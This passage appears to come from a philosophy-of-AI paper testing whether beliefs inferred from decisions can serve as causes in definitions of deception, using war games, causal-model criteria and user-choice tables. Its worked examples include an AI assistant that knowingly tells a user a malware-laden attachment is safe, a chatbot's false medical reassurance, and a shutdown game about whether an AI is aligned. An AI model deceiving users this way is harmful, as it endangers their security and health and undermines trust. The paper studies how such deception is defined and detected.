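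Savage's axioms do not exclude target B. They require a person to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, which B does, but they do not require the differences in value between outcomes to be the same size in every state. His theorem would assign both targets a credence of 0.9. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, work within Savage's framework and give axioms for preferences that vary with events. The person's choices do not determine a unique probability distribution in their representation, so they give an economic reason for selecting one as the person's subjective probabilities.

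Cases like target B can arise because a speaker can change how much a target cares about an outcome as well as how likely the target thinks it is. Suppose a target has a credence of 0.4 that the speaker is strong. At the original payoffs it attacks, because attacking earns 0.6 on average and holding back earns 0.4. A weak speaker then describes, accurately, how badly a war against a strong opponent would go. This makes the target care twice as much about choosing correctly if the speaker is strong. Holding back is now worth 0.8 on average, so the target holds back.

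The target's credence is still 0.4, but the belief attributed to it has changed from "weak" to "strong". If the speaker gave the description to prevent an attack, the speaker meets all three conditions for deception, even though it said nothing false and did not change the target's mind about the speaker's strength.

### Attributing beliefs and desires together

The umbrella problem is one case of an objection that Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach made in 1957 to logical behaviourism, the attempt to translate statements about the mind into statements about behaviour. They argued that no belief leads to any particular behaviour on its own. *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which Gene expects rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain.

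A desire, like a belief, doesn't determine behaviour on its own. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* explains, someone who wants to stay dry will carry an umbrella only if they think it might rain. So a behavioural definition of either belief or desire has to mention the other.

In *Perceiving*, Chisholm tries to define an attitude without mentioning other attitudes, starting with the simplest he can find, expectation. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. The definition might say only that he is in a bodily state that would be satisfied if he met her there and upset if he didn't. But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else. He might go to the station thinking it is the bus terminal, and be surprised to find her. He might not care whether she comes, or something he wants more might distract him. To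 exclude these cases, the definition has to mention what Jones thinks he sees, where he thinks he is and what he wants, which are the kinds of attitude it was supposed to replace.

In a footnote, Chisholm discusses a definition by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite that closely resembles the decision-based test. Braithwaite proposes that a man believes p if, when p becomes relevant, he does something that would tend to satisfy his desires if p were true and would not if p were false. Chisholm's counterexample is people who have gone over Niagara Falls wishing to survive and believing correctly that the water at the bottom was deep. Going over the falls was unlikely to satisfy that wish even though the water was deep, so the definition implies that they did not believe it was deep.

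Ward and colleagues' test handles this case better because it compares the daredevil's choice with what the daredevil would do if better informed. Someone who would still go over the falls if they knew the water was deep, but would stay home if they knew it was shallow, counts as believing it is deep. However, two of Chisholm's other complaints apply to both definitions. The first is that a definition like Braithwaite's makes it hard to distinguish believing a proposition from acting on it, a distinction Ward and colleagues deliberately give up. The second is that desire still has to be defined.

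Faking causes trouble for the same reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Geach's point led to the later argument that someone who isn't in pain may behave exactly like someone who is, if they want badly enough to seem in pain. Similarly, an investigator who has seen through a fraud might pay the fraudster's fee to gather evidence. If the modeller assumes that the investigator wants to make money, the payment suggests that the investigator has been deceived. A modeller who knows that the investigator wants evidence can't draw that conclusion, because the investigator would pay even knowing that the scheme was a fraud.

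One reply to Chisholm and Geach is to attribute a person's attitudes all together instead of one at a time. Functionalists, who define mental states by the roles they play, took up this idea. On their view, believing that it will rain is whatever state combines with wanting to stay dry to make a person take an umbrella. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that attributing attitudes together means giving up on reducing each mental state to behaviour. A modeller who only wants to know whether a user was deceived does not need that reduction, but would have a much bigger problem if many combinations of belief and desire fitted the user's behaviour equally well.

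### Why more behaviour does not settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that many combinations of wants and ways of acting on them fit the same behavior. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. It divides a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into a policy π. The planner covers everything between wanting and acting, including biases and poor reasoning, so it would also have to account for a false belief. An observer who sees only the policy has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

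The observer can explain a policy π with any reward function R, because there is always a planner p that ignores R and produces π, which satisfies p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and environment, so more data cannot help.

They also construct three pairs that fit any policy. Here is what these pairs mean for a war-game target that attacks only if it sees a retreat:

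- The target wants nothing, and follows its rule whatever the rewards.
- It wants only to follow this rule, and takes whichever action gives the most immediate reward.
- It wants only to break the rule, and always takes the action that gives the least immediate reward.

None of these descriptions includes a belief about the speaker's strength. Adding the target's informed choices to the data would not rule these descriptions out, because the same constructions also work for the larger policy.

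Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd pairs like these. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and by that measure the absurd pairs are among the simplest. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the absurd ones contain little else, while a sensible account of someone's goals and biases takes longer to write down. Any sensible pair also has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is shortest.

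Watching the person in more situations doesn't help either. If an observer knows that someone always chooses perfectly, seeing their choices in every possible environment reveals what they want, except for the scale it is measured on. But if the person's rationality is unknown, the observer can always attribute the choices to how the person plans rather than to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about how people plan or what they want, and that observation alone cannot supply these. They suggest that people must already share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

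### Inverse planning

The most common assumption is that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently. An observer who assumes this can infer people's beliefs and desires together from their actions, a method called inverse planning.

Suppose that in a small version of the war game, the observer doesn't know whether the target's credence that the speaker is strong is 0.9 or 0.99, or whether the prize for attacking a weak speaker is 1 or 19. All four combinations seem equally likely. A rational target would attack only if its credence was 0.9 and the prize was 19. So if the target holds back, the observer rules out that combination and is left with three. The probability that the target's credence is 0.99 rises from one half to two thirds. If the observer then finds out that the prize was 19, the credence must be 0.99.

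*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people reason this way about one another. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck share two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student sees the Korean truck nearby but walks past it to look behind a building, where he finds the Lebanese truck. He then goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this as an animation judged that he liked Mexican food best and had probably believed, falsely, that the Mexican truck was behind the building.

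Baker and colleagues built a model to explain such judgements. In it, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by the rules of probability, and chooses actions according to their expected utility. Each truck has some value to him, and every step subtracts a little utility. He is more likely to take better actions, but he doesn't always take the best one. The observer starts with a range of possible beliefs and desires, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the student's path.

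How far the student has to walk matters for the same reason that the stakes matter in the war game. By the decision-based test, the student would also count as believing that the Mexican truck was behind the building, since he went to look and wouldn't have gone had he known it wasn't there. But he might make a short detour even if he thought the truck was unlikely to be there. The model can take the distance into account and infer how strongly he believed it was.

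In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 73 such scenarios and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the character liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. In the second, 176 participants saw only a character's path and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The figures below are each model's correlations with participants' average ratings.

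| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Character always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rules of thumb based on movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model in which characters know everything fails on beliefs because it cannot represent false ones. The model with free walking does almost as badly. The movement rules are a stronger alternative because they predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, though they needed ten fitted weights. For the carts, they needed another 48 and still did much worse than the full model. The evidence that people infer beliefs and desires jointly therefore comes more from the whole set of results than from the belief ratings alone.

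The experiments measured how people attribute beliefs to cartoon characters, which have no real beliefs, so they could not test whether the attributions were accurate. Baker and colleagues also excluded five of their 78 scenarios because the behaviour in them made no sense for a rational character. Their model rules out state-dependent utility by assuming that each truck's value does not depend on where the trucks are parked. If an observer considered both target A and target B possible, and both chose equally reliably, no sequence of choices would change the observer's odds between them.

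Baker and colleagues think that people may well plan efficiently when they walk towards food, but that observers may wrongly expect the same rationality elsewhere. Systematic mistakes are a particular problem, because an observer whose model allows only for random slips will take a repeated mistake as evidence of what the person wants or believes. For example, someone who has read a chatbot's false reassurance about a lump may not believe it, but may keep putting off seeing a doctor out of fear. An observer who assumes sensible planning will conclude that they believed the chatbot.

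## Testing the belief variable against the criteria for an apt model

In the ordinary account of deception, the speaker's message causes the target to believe something, and that belief causes the target to act. A belief that the modeller has inferred from the action may not be able to serve as this intermediate cause, even if the modeller knows exactly what the target wants.

Philosophers who analyse causation with causal models have argued about which variables a model may contain, and McDonald surveys their criteria in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*. A model has no content until someone interprets it by deciding what each value of each variable stands for. Whether the interpreted model is apt depends on the situation and the purpose. McDonald's purpose is to analyse what causes what. Anyone who defines deception as causing a false belief must also judge what causes what, so the same criteria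 apply.

Philosophers agree on four criteria for an apt model: accuracy, exclusivity, exhaustivity and distinctness. They disagree about the rest. A belief variable defined by a decision can meet exclusivity and exhaustivity, but it fails distinctness when the model also includes that decision as a variable. Accuracy requires distinctness, so such a model fails accuracy too.

### Accuracy, exclusivity and exhaustivity

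A model is accurate if everything it implies about the situation is true. On McDonald's account, its exogenous variables must have the values they actually had, its equations must hold, and its interpretation must satisfy the other three agreed criteria. (Some philosophers argue that idealised models can be more useful than accurate ones, but McDonald sets this aside.)

Whether the test sets the belief variable correctly depends on what the variable stands for. If a value of 1 means "acts as though the speaker were strong", the test is correct by definition. If it means "thinks that the speaker is strong", the model can be wrong about what the target believes. In the shutdown game, for example, the variable would then imply that the human thinks the AI is aligned, when the human's credence is only 0.5.

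Exclusivity requires that no two values of a variable can hold at once. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example of a violation, a single variable is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. Both rocks could hit, but the model can't represent that. It also can't represent both missing, so the bottle's shattering never depends on Suzy's throw. The belief variable meets this criterion because the test never attributes both beliefs at once.

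Exhaustivity requires a variable's values to cover every possibility, and what counts as possible depends on what the modeller holds fixed. McDonald illustrates this in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* with Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" is exhaustive if the factory's range is fixed, but not if a chip could have been any colour.

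In the original war game, the values "believes strong" and "believes weak" cover everything the target can do. If the target can also send out scouts, the variable needs a third value, "neither". Even then, the variable has no value if the speaker's army goes home before the target can choose, because there is no decision to compare with the target's informed choices. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a similar gap in a model with one variable for whether Jones dies shortly before his 80th birthday or lives on, and another for whether he was born. If he was never born, the first variable has no value. A modeller can repair the belief variable by adding a value for "made no decision", so exhaustivity is not a serious obstacle.

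### Distinctness

The distinctness criterion rules out necessary connections between the values of different variables. An apple can't be crimson without being red, and a table can't be made entirely of wood unless its left half is. If a model used separate variables for the two facts in either example, one would depend on the other, but not causally.

Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of Martha, who says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she could not have said it loudly, but saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. A model with separate variables for whether she says "hello" and whether she says it loudly allows a meaningless intervention in which she does not say "hello" but says it loudly.

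Now take the war game. Let D be 1 if the target attacks and 0 if it holds back. Let B be 1 if the test attributes the belief that the speaker is strong, and 0 if it attributes the belief that the speaker is weak. An informed target would hold back against a strong speaker and attack a weak one, so

B = 1 − D

This equation looks like the ones for the forest fire, but it holds by definition. No intervention could break it.

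| | Holds back (D = 0) | Attacks (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Believes "strong" (B = 1) | Possible | Impossible |
| Believes "weak" (B = 0) | Impossible | Possible |

The two variables in the Martha example rule out one of their four combinations of values, while B and D rule out two, because B is just D with its values swapped. Adding the option of sending scouts doesn't help, because that decision always goes with the belief "neither". An ordinary belief would allow every combination, since people sometimes attack opponents they think are strong, whether out of pride, under orders or by mistake.

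Some philosophers state the requirement as independent manipulability, meaning that every combination of values must be possible. McDonald notes that this seems to follow from distinctness, provided that "possible" means the same thing in both.

A defender of the belief variable could appeal to that proviso. In another of McDonald's examples, a single switch controls two lamps, one lit when the switch is up and the other when it is down. If the wiring is fixed, the lamps can't both be on, so they can't have separate variables. But if someone could have added another wire, both lamps could be on, so they need separate variables. In the same way, the impossible combinations in the war game become possible if the target could have had other preferences. A target that enjoyed fighting strong opponents and avoided weak ones would attack if it knew the speaker was strong. When that target attacks,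 the test attributes to it the belief that the speaker is strong.

However, a model that lets preferences vary in this way should have a variable for them. The problem returns with three variables, because the target's preferences and decision together determine the attributed belief. No one can change the belief while leaving the other two alone. The belief is linked to the decision by definition, unlike the lamps, which were linked only by their wiring.

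Causal claims depend on interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, ask which actions in the world count as interventions on a variable in a model. They suggest that an action presumably counts as an intervention on a treatment only if it changes the treatment in the right way and leaves other things unchanged. To find out whether B causes D, someone would have to change B in this way and see whether D changed too.

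Someone trying to intervene on the belief variable B could destroy the only bridge between the armies, which forces the target to hold back. Read literally, the test then implies that the target believes the speaker is strong, but this intervention acts on the decision D. Changing the target's preferences can change the attributed belief without changing what the target actually believes. Showing the target convincing evidence of the speaker's strength would change B only by first changing what the target does.

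These actions would also have different effects on whatever the target did next. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a similar ambiguity in total cholesterol, which it treats as unsuitable as a cause. Total cholesterol combines kinds that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind goes up. The belief variable has a more serious problem, because there is no suitable intervention on it for the decision that defines it, so it can't be a cause of that decision.

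### The logical connection argument

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers used similar reasoning to argue that people's reasons don't cause their actions. Abraham Melden made this argument in his 1961 book *Free Action*. Suppose a driver raises an arm to signal a turn, and we explain the action by saying the driver wanted to signal. Following David Hume, Melden held that a cause must be logically separate from its effect. But we can't say what the driver's want is without mentioning the action the driver wants to perform. Melden concluded that the want explains the action without causing it. This reasoning became known as the logical connection argument.

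Donald Davidson replied in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" that logical connections hold between descriptions, whereas causal connections hold between the events described. If a spark caused a fire, we can describe the spark as "the cause of the fire". It is then trivially true that the cause of the fire caused the fire, but the spark still caused it. Likewise, the driver's want can cause the signal even though we describe the want by mentioning the signal.

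Davidson's reply is generally thought to defeat the argument in its original form, but it helps the belief variable only if "believes that the speaker is strong" describes something other than the decision. The spark is distinct from the fire because it has its own time and place and could have landed on wet leaves without starting one. In the war game, the belief is not distinct from the decision in this way, because the test for it refers only to what the target does and what it would do if it were better informed.

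A human target has something besides her decision that "the belief that made her hold back" might describe, such as a brain state, and that state might well cause her decision. But a variable for that state must be able to take either value, whatever she decides. Her decision would then be evidence of her belief rather than its definition, so Davidson's reply supports a different variable from the one the test supplies.

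A related dispute is over whether a push on a door and a hard push are one event or two. Davidson thought they were one event under two descriptions. Halpern and Hitchcock call this a pseudoproblem and recommend building a model that correctly describes the effects of interventions. By that standard too, a variable doesn't belong in the model alongside the decision if no one can intervene on it separately.

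### Keeping belief out of the graph

Ward and colleagues avoid this problem because their graph of the war game has variables only for the speaker's type, the two decisions and the two utilities. They treat belief as a description of how the target behaves with and without extra information, so the requirement that variables be distinct doesn't apply to it.

A belief of this kind can still be caused, because Halpern and Hitchcock's definition of causation allows any logical combination of variable values to be an effect. If the weak speaker had retreated, the target would have attacked, so the speaker's defence caused the target to hold back. In this game the belief amounts to nothing more than holding back, so the defence also caused the belief. But the belief then can't explain the decision. "The target held back because it believed the speaker was strong" would mean only that the target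 held back because it did what an informed target would do against a strong speaker, which is to hold back.

Another gap in the definition of deception is that none of its three conditions explicitly requires the speaker to have caused the target's false belief. Ward and colleagues explain the false-belief condition as meaning that the target "is in fact caused to have a false belief", but the condition itself contains no causal term.

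Suppose fog hides the speaker from the target one time in ten, and the speaker can't tell when. A target that sees nothing relies on its prior credence of 0.9 that the speaker is strong, and holds back. A weak speaker gets 2 by defending. If it retreats, it gets 1 when the target sees it and 3 when there is fog, which averages 1.2, so it defends to prevent an attack. If there happens to be fog, all three conditions still hold: the speaker intends the target's decision, the target falsely believes by the test that the speaker is strong, and the speaker doesn't believe it. Yet the target never saw the defence and would have held back whatever the speaker did. On Carson's account, this is an attempt to deceive that had no effect.

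Sahbane and colleagues require the speaker to cause the target's decision intentionally. If "cause" means that the speaker's action made a difference on this occasion, this requirement excludes the foggy-day example. But the requirement still applies to the decision, so "the speaker caused a false belief" means that the speaker caused a decision which the test classifies as a false belief. The speaker can meet it by causing the decision in any way, even one unrelated to what the target thinks.

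### Placing the belief elsewhere in the model

A modeller who wants belief to be a cause could attach it to the target's policy. Hammond and colleagues' framework allows graphs with an extra variable for each agent's policy. In the war game, the target's policy is to attack only if it sees a retreat. The policy is distinct from any one decision, because the same policy leads the target to hold back on one occasion and attack on another, and the target's troops might attack in breach of it. A policy can therefore help to cause a decision.

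It is less clear that a policy can be the false belief. The target's policy amounts to treating defenders as strong and retreaters as weak. It is the same whether today's speaker is strong or weak, so it isn't false about this speaker. Today's defence can't have caused it either, because the target adopts its policy before seeing what the speaker does. The speaker's policy might have caused it, if the target adapted to how the speaker usually behaves. A policy variable therefore suits the claim that years of bluffing have shaped how targets respond to a defence, but not the claim that a weak speaker deceived a target today.

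Alternatively, the modeller could infer a belief from one decision and use it to explain a later one. Suppose the target in the guessing game bets twice before it learns the number, and its first bet is on 1. Using the test, the modeller infers that the target believes X is 1, and uses this belief to explain why the second bet is also on 1. Any pair of bets is possible, so the belief variable meets the distinctness criterion.

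But suppose a clerk writes 2 on the first betting slip by mistake. This changes the recorded bet and the belief that the modeller infers from it, yet the target still places its second bet on 1 because it hasn't changed its mind. The first bet predicts the second without causing it, because both depend on how likely the target thinks each number is.

A modeller may only need to make predictions, and bets are much easier to record than thoughts. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* defends choosing variables on such grounds, including the limits of the available measurements and data. These are good reasons to include the first bet in the model and treat it as evidence of what the target believes, but not to count the attributed belief as a cause of the second bet.

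The remaining option is to add a variable for the target's credence between the speaker's action and the target's decision, so that the decision depends on the credence. In the war game, a target that knows the speaker is honest has a credence of 1 after the speaker defends and 0 after it retreats. If the speaker always defends, defending leaves the target's credence unchanged.

A variable for the target's credence that the speaker defended meets the distinctness criterion. A target with a credence of 0.9 might still attack by mistake, and the modeller can set the credence to 0.2 and work out that the target would attack even though the speaker defended. The variable also restores the ordinary order of events, in which the message changes the target's mind and the target then acts. But the modeller has to supply an equation for how messages change the credence, and needs some evidence about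 the credence besides the decision it is meant to explain.

### The disputed criteria

Only four criteria are generally accepted, as McDonald explains, so failing one of the others is less serious. Several of the others are still useful for comparing decision-based belief with credence.

On one proposal, a model should represent only serious possibilities. A simple counterfactual theory implies that the Queen's failure to water somebody's plants causes them to die, because they would have lived if she had watered them. The theory no longer implies this if the model leaves out her watering them because it was never a serious possibility. In the war game's main equilibrium, the target never believes that the speaker is weak, since the speaker never retreats. That belief is a serious possibility only if honesty is one, and there is good reason to assume that it is when defining deception.

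The informed choices are more doubtful. In the shutdown game, for example, perhaps no human could ever see whether the AI was aligned. The proposal restricts the values of variables, not the situations a modeller uses to define them, but someone who accepts it might reasonably object to a belief that depends on such a remote situation. McDonald worries more generally that if people decide which possibilities are serious, what causes what will depend partly on people.

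A second proposal is that variables should represent only intrinsic properties, roughly those a thing has regardless of what happens elsewhere. Without this rule, a model could imply that Plato grieved because someone alive today has the property of being such that Socrates died in Athens. Decision-based belief is not intrinsic, because raising the reward for attacking a weak speaker can reverse it without changing the target's credence.

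A strict rule would exclude too much, though. Xanthippe became a widow because of something that happened to her husband, Socrates, but becoming a widow could still have made her sad. McDonald suggests that excluding only purely extrinsic properties may be better. That rule would still allow decision-based belief, because it depends partly on what the target does.

Others would require variables to represent natural properties, or at least not gerrymandered ones. By this criterion, the value "neither" is the weakest part of the variable, because it groups cases that have little in common except that the test can't classify them. It covers both a target that sends scouts because it is unsure and someone who carries an umbrella every day while feeling certain that it will rain.

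Proportionality favours causes that are enough to produce their effects and contain no unnecessary detail. Decision-based belief matches the decision perfectly, but only because it is the decision under another name. The criterion is a more informative test of credence. At the original stakes, the target holds back whether its credence is 0.6 or 0.9, so the exact figure is unnecessary detail in explaining this decision. A coarser variable, for whether the target thinks the speaker is more likely strong than weak, would be more proportional. This gives some support to treating belief as all or nothing when the modeller has only one decision to explain. If the stakes vary between decisions, the exact figure matters.

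### Stability under added variables

Many philosophers also want causal verdicts to be stable, so that they don't keep changing as a modeller adds or removes variables, though some changes are welcome. If a model has variables only for Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the bottle, both throws count as causes of the shattering. Adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle gives the verdict most people want, that only Suzy's throw was a cause.

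Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that adding more variables could in principle keep reversing a verdict about causation for ever, even if each addition preserves the relations among the existing variables. He also shows that, under suitable assumptions about which states of affairs are more normal than others, a new variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, but later additions can't turn it back.

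Decision-based belief does well on stability, which counts against using stability as the only criterion. Suppose a modeller inserts B between the speaker's defence and the target's decision, so that the defence sets B to 1 and the target holds back when B is 1. The defence still counts as a cause of the target's holding back. But the model now also implies that the attributed belief caused the decision. That can't be right if the belief and the decision are the same thing, and only the distinctness criterion rules it out.

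### When a model can leave out credence

The last disputed criterion concerns variables that a model leaves out. No model can include everything that happens between a cause and its effect. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald argues that only some of these omissions are harmless.

Suppose Suzy throws a rock, which hits a window and breaks it. Her throw affects whether the window breaks only through the hit, so the hit fully mediates between the throw and the window breaking. A variable partially mediates if only some of the influence passes through it.

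McDonald's example of partial mediation starts with an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a king's coffee. A bodyguard has already put an antidote in it, as he does every morning. The king survives, and most people would say that the antidote had nothing to do with it. The obvious model has three variables:

survives = max(no poison, antidote)

This equation has the same form as the one for a forest fire that either lightning or a match is enough to start. When both occur, we naturally count each as a cause of the fire. The assassin's restraint and the antidote are also both present, so any rule that identifies causes from the equations will count the antidote as a cause if it counts the match as one. Philosophers call this the problem of structural isomorphs, meaning situations that share a model but seem to differ in what causes what.

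McDonald's solution is to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison:

neutralised = min(poison, antidote)

survives = max(no poison, neutralised)

The antidote can now affect the king only by neutralising poison. With no poison in the cup, the king survives whatever the bodyguard does. The rule McDonald uses to find causes lets the modeller imagine other circumstances, but only if the variables between the candidate cause and the effect keep their actual values. Imagining poison in the cup breaks this condition, because the antidote would then neutralise the poison, and no neutralisation actually occurred. So the antidote no longer counts as a cause. Neutralisation only partially mediates between the poison and the king's survival, because poison also affects survival directly when there is no antidote.

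McDonald proposes a criterion called Evident Mediation, which requires a model to include anything that would partially mediate between two of its variables. Gallow had already defended part of this idea in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, which presents a theory whose verdicts stay the same when a modeller removes an inessential variable. According to McDonald, the main way for a variable to be inessential on Gallow's view is to mediate fully. They disagree about whether this is enough to solve the problem of structural isomorphs. Gallow also distinguishes between normal and abnormal states of a system, which McDonald thinks is unnecessary.

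Neither applies these conditions to deception, but the conditions extend naturally to a target's credence. They can't extend to decision-based belief, because a mediator has to be distinct from the variables on either side of it. In the war game, the target's payoff depends only on the speaker's strength and the target's own choice. The speaker's defence can therefore influence a rational target only by affecting how likely the target thinks it is that the speaker is strong. Credence fully mediates this influence, so the modeller may leave credence out.

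To that extent, the conditions support Ward and colleagues' graph, which is adequate for asking whether the defence caused the target to hold back. But a full mediator can be left out safely only when the question is about the remaining variables. The graph can't show whether the defence changed the target's credence, which was part of the dispute over whether the speaker that always defends deceives anyone.

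If a message can influence the decision by another route, the omission is no longer harmless. Suppose a target has a credence of 0.4 that the speaker is strong. A weak speaker sends an envoy, who falsely claims that it is strong. In one version the lie is convincing and raises the target's credence to 0.9. In another it raises the credence only to 0.45, but the envoy also offers a tribute worth 0.3 if the target holds back. (Suppose that strong speakers offer the same tribute, so that the offer is not itself a sign of weakness.)

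| Situation | Credence that the speaker is strong | Average payoff for holding back | Average payoff for attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No envoy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Attack |
| Convincing lie | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Hold back |
| Weak lie and tribute | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Hold back |
| Tribute without the lie | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Hold back |

The speaker deceives the target in the first version and pays it not to attack in the second, but a model with variables only for the envoy and the decision is the same for both. In each, the target holds back if the envoy comes and attacks if not. The decision-based test can't distinguish the versions either. Even with the tribute on offer, a target that knew the speaker was weak would attack, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0.3, so in both versions the test attributes to the target the false belief that the speaker is strong.

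In the second version, credence partially mediates between the envoy and the decision, so Evident Mediation requires the modeller to include it. The modeller can then hold credence at 0.4 and see that the tribute would have been enough without the lie. If there had been no tribute, the lie would have failed, because a target with a credence of 0.45 would earn more by attacking. The same requirement would apply to threats and orders, and to a person who follows a chatbot's advice without believing what it told them.

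## Handling users who do not act on what they are told

A modeller who infers beliefs from decisions can misjudge people who follow a chatbot's advice without believing what it told them, and people who believe it but do nothing. The modeller can also misjudge a careful user who picks an option that makes sense whether or not the chatbot told the truth.

### An unsafe file

Suppose an AI assistant tells a user that an email attachment is safe, although it knows the file contains malware. The user can open the file, delete it, or scan it first. The illustrative payoffs below assume that a scan takes some time and always finds any malware.

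| User's choice | File is safe | File is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | −100 |
| Scan first | 6 | −1 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 |

If c is the user's credence that the file is safe, opening it earns 10c − 100(1 − c) on average, or 110c − 100. Scanning earns 6c − (1 − c), or 7c − 1. Scanning therefore beats deleting when c is above 1/7 (about 0.14), and beats opening when c is below 99/103 (about 0.96).

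Suppose the lie raised the user's credence from 0.5 to 0.9. Scanning was the best choice before the lie and remains so, because it now earns 5.3 on average while opening would lose 1. An informed user would open a safe file and delete an unsafe one. Scanning matches neither choice, so we can't attribute a belief to the user under Ward and colleagues' test, as with the scouts in the war game. Deception requires a false belief, so the lie doesn't count as deception. The AI doesn't meet the intention condition either, since it wanted the user to open the file, not scan it.

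If the user cannot scan the file, opening it is worthwhile only if 110c − 100 is above 0, which requires a credence above about 0.91. At 0.9 the user deletes the file, just as someone who knew it was unsafe would. By the test, the user therefore believes that the file is unsafe. That belief is true, so the user counts as having seen through the lie, even though the AI has made them 90% sure that the file is safe.

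| Credence that the file is safe | Choice if scanning is possible | Attributed belief | Choice if it isn't | Attributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Delete | "Unsafe" | Delete | "Unsafe" |
| 0.5 | Scan | Neither | Delete | "Unsafe" |
| 0.9 | Scan | Neither | Delete | "Unsafe" |
| 0.93 | Scan | Neither | Open | "Safe" |
| 0.97 | Open | "Safe" | Open | "Safe" |

The lie could still contribute to harm, even though the user who heard it scanned the file and found the malware. Suppose that before the user scans the file, a second AI repeats the claim and is just as convincing. The first lie raised the user's odds that the file is safe from 1:1 to 9:1. The second raises them to 81:1, a credence of about 0.99, and the user opens the file. A modeller who checked the first message on its own would have found no deception, yet without that message the user would have scanned the file.

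### Why a user might not act

Caution is only one reason a user's choice may not match what the user thinks. In each case below, the AI falsely says the file is safe.

| Case | Example | Credence in "safe" | Attributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decision at stake | The file is on a stranger's computer, and the user asks out of curiosity | High | None, as there is no decision to test |
| Hedging or checking | The user scans the file | 0.9 | Neither |
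| Distrust and doing the opposite | The user assumes the AI is lying and deletes the file | Low | "Unsafe" (true) |
| Believing without acting | An employer's rule requires the user to delete all attachments | High | Neither |
| Acting without believing | The file is worth 1,000 if safe and there is no time to scan, so the user takes the risk | 0.3 | "Safe" (false) |
| Acting much later | The user is away, and opens the file a month later | High | None at first, then "safe" (false) |

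The test gives the right answer about the distrustful user, who was not deceived. It also gives a defensible answer about the employee, whose deletion isn't evidence of belief because they would delete the file whatever they believed about it. But a modeller who didn't know about the rule would expect an employee who knew the file was safe to open it, and would wrongly conclude that this employee thinks it is unsafe.

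A user who checks an AI's claim may or may not believe it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a participant who had used an AI's advice explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The user in the file example also checks, but is 90% sure that the AI is right. In both cases, checking was less trouble than a mistake would have been.

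Fear of embarrassment can also keep people from acting on what they believe. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students about answers from AI systems and from human experts. The students trusted the experts more but seldom consulted them because they feared looking incompetent. Anyone who inferred the students' trust from whom they asked would have wrongly concluded that they trusted the AI systems more.

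The opposite case, acting without believing, is harder to judge. At a prize of 1,000, the user should open the file whenever c is above 100/1,100, or about 0.09. If the lie raised the user's credence from 0.05 to 0.3, it changed the decision and caused the loss, although the user thought all along that the file was probably unsafe. The user was not deceived on Carson's account, but was deceived under Ward and colleagues' definition. Their argument for acceptance has some force here, because the lie did everything the AI needed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people accepted an AI's advice despite reservations about the system, so such users are probably not rare.

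A delay causes a different problem. A user who opens the file a month later acts as though it is safe, but a colleague may have vouched for it in the meantime. The test identifies what the user believed when they made the decision, so the modeller still has to show that the belief came from the AI's message.

The modeller often sees no decision. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how people question chatbots' answers, notes that chat records mostly do not show users' later decisions. A user who thanks the AI and logs off could belong in any row of the table.

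### Players who act against their own stated beliefs

All of these users choose sensibly given what they believe and want. Real people may not, and economists have tested whether they do by comparing players' stated beliefs with their choices.

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker had people play 14 two-player games with three possible actions per player. Participants also stated how likely they thought their opponent was to take each action, which makes it possible to calculate which action they should have expected to earn the most from. According to an earlier version of the paper, participants failed to choose that action in almost half of the games.

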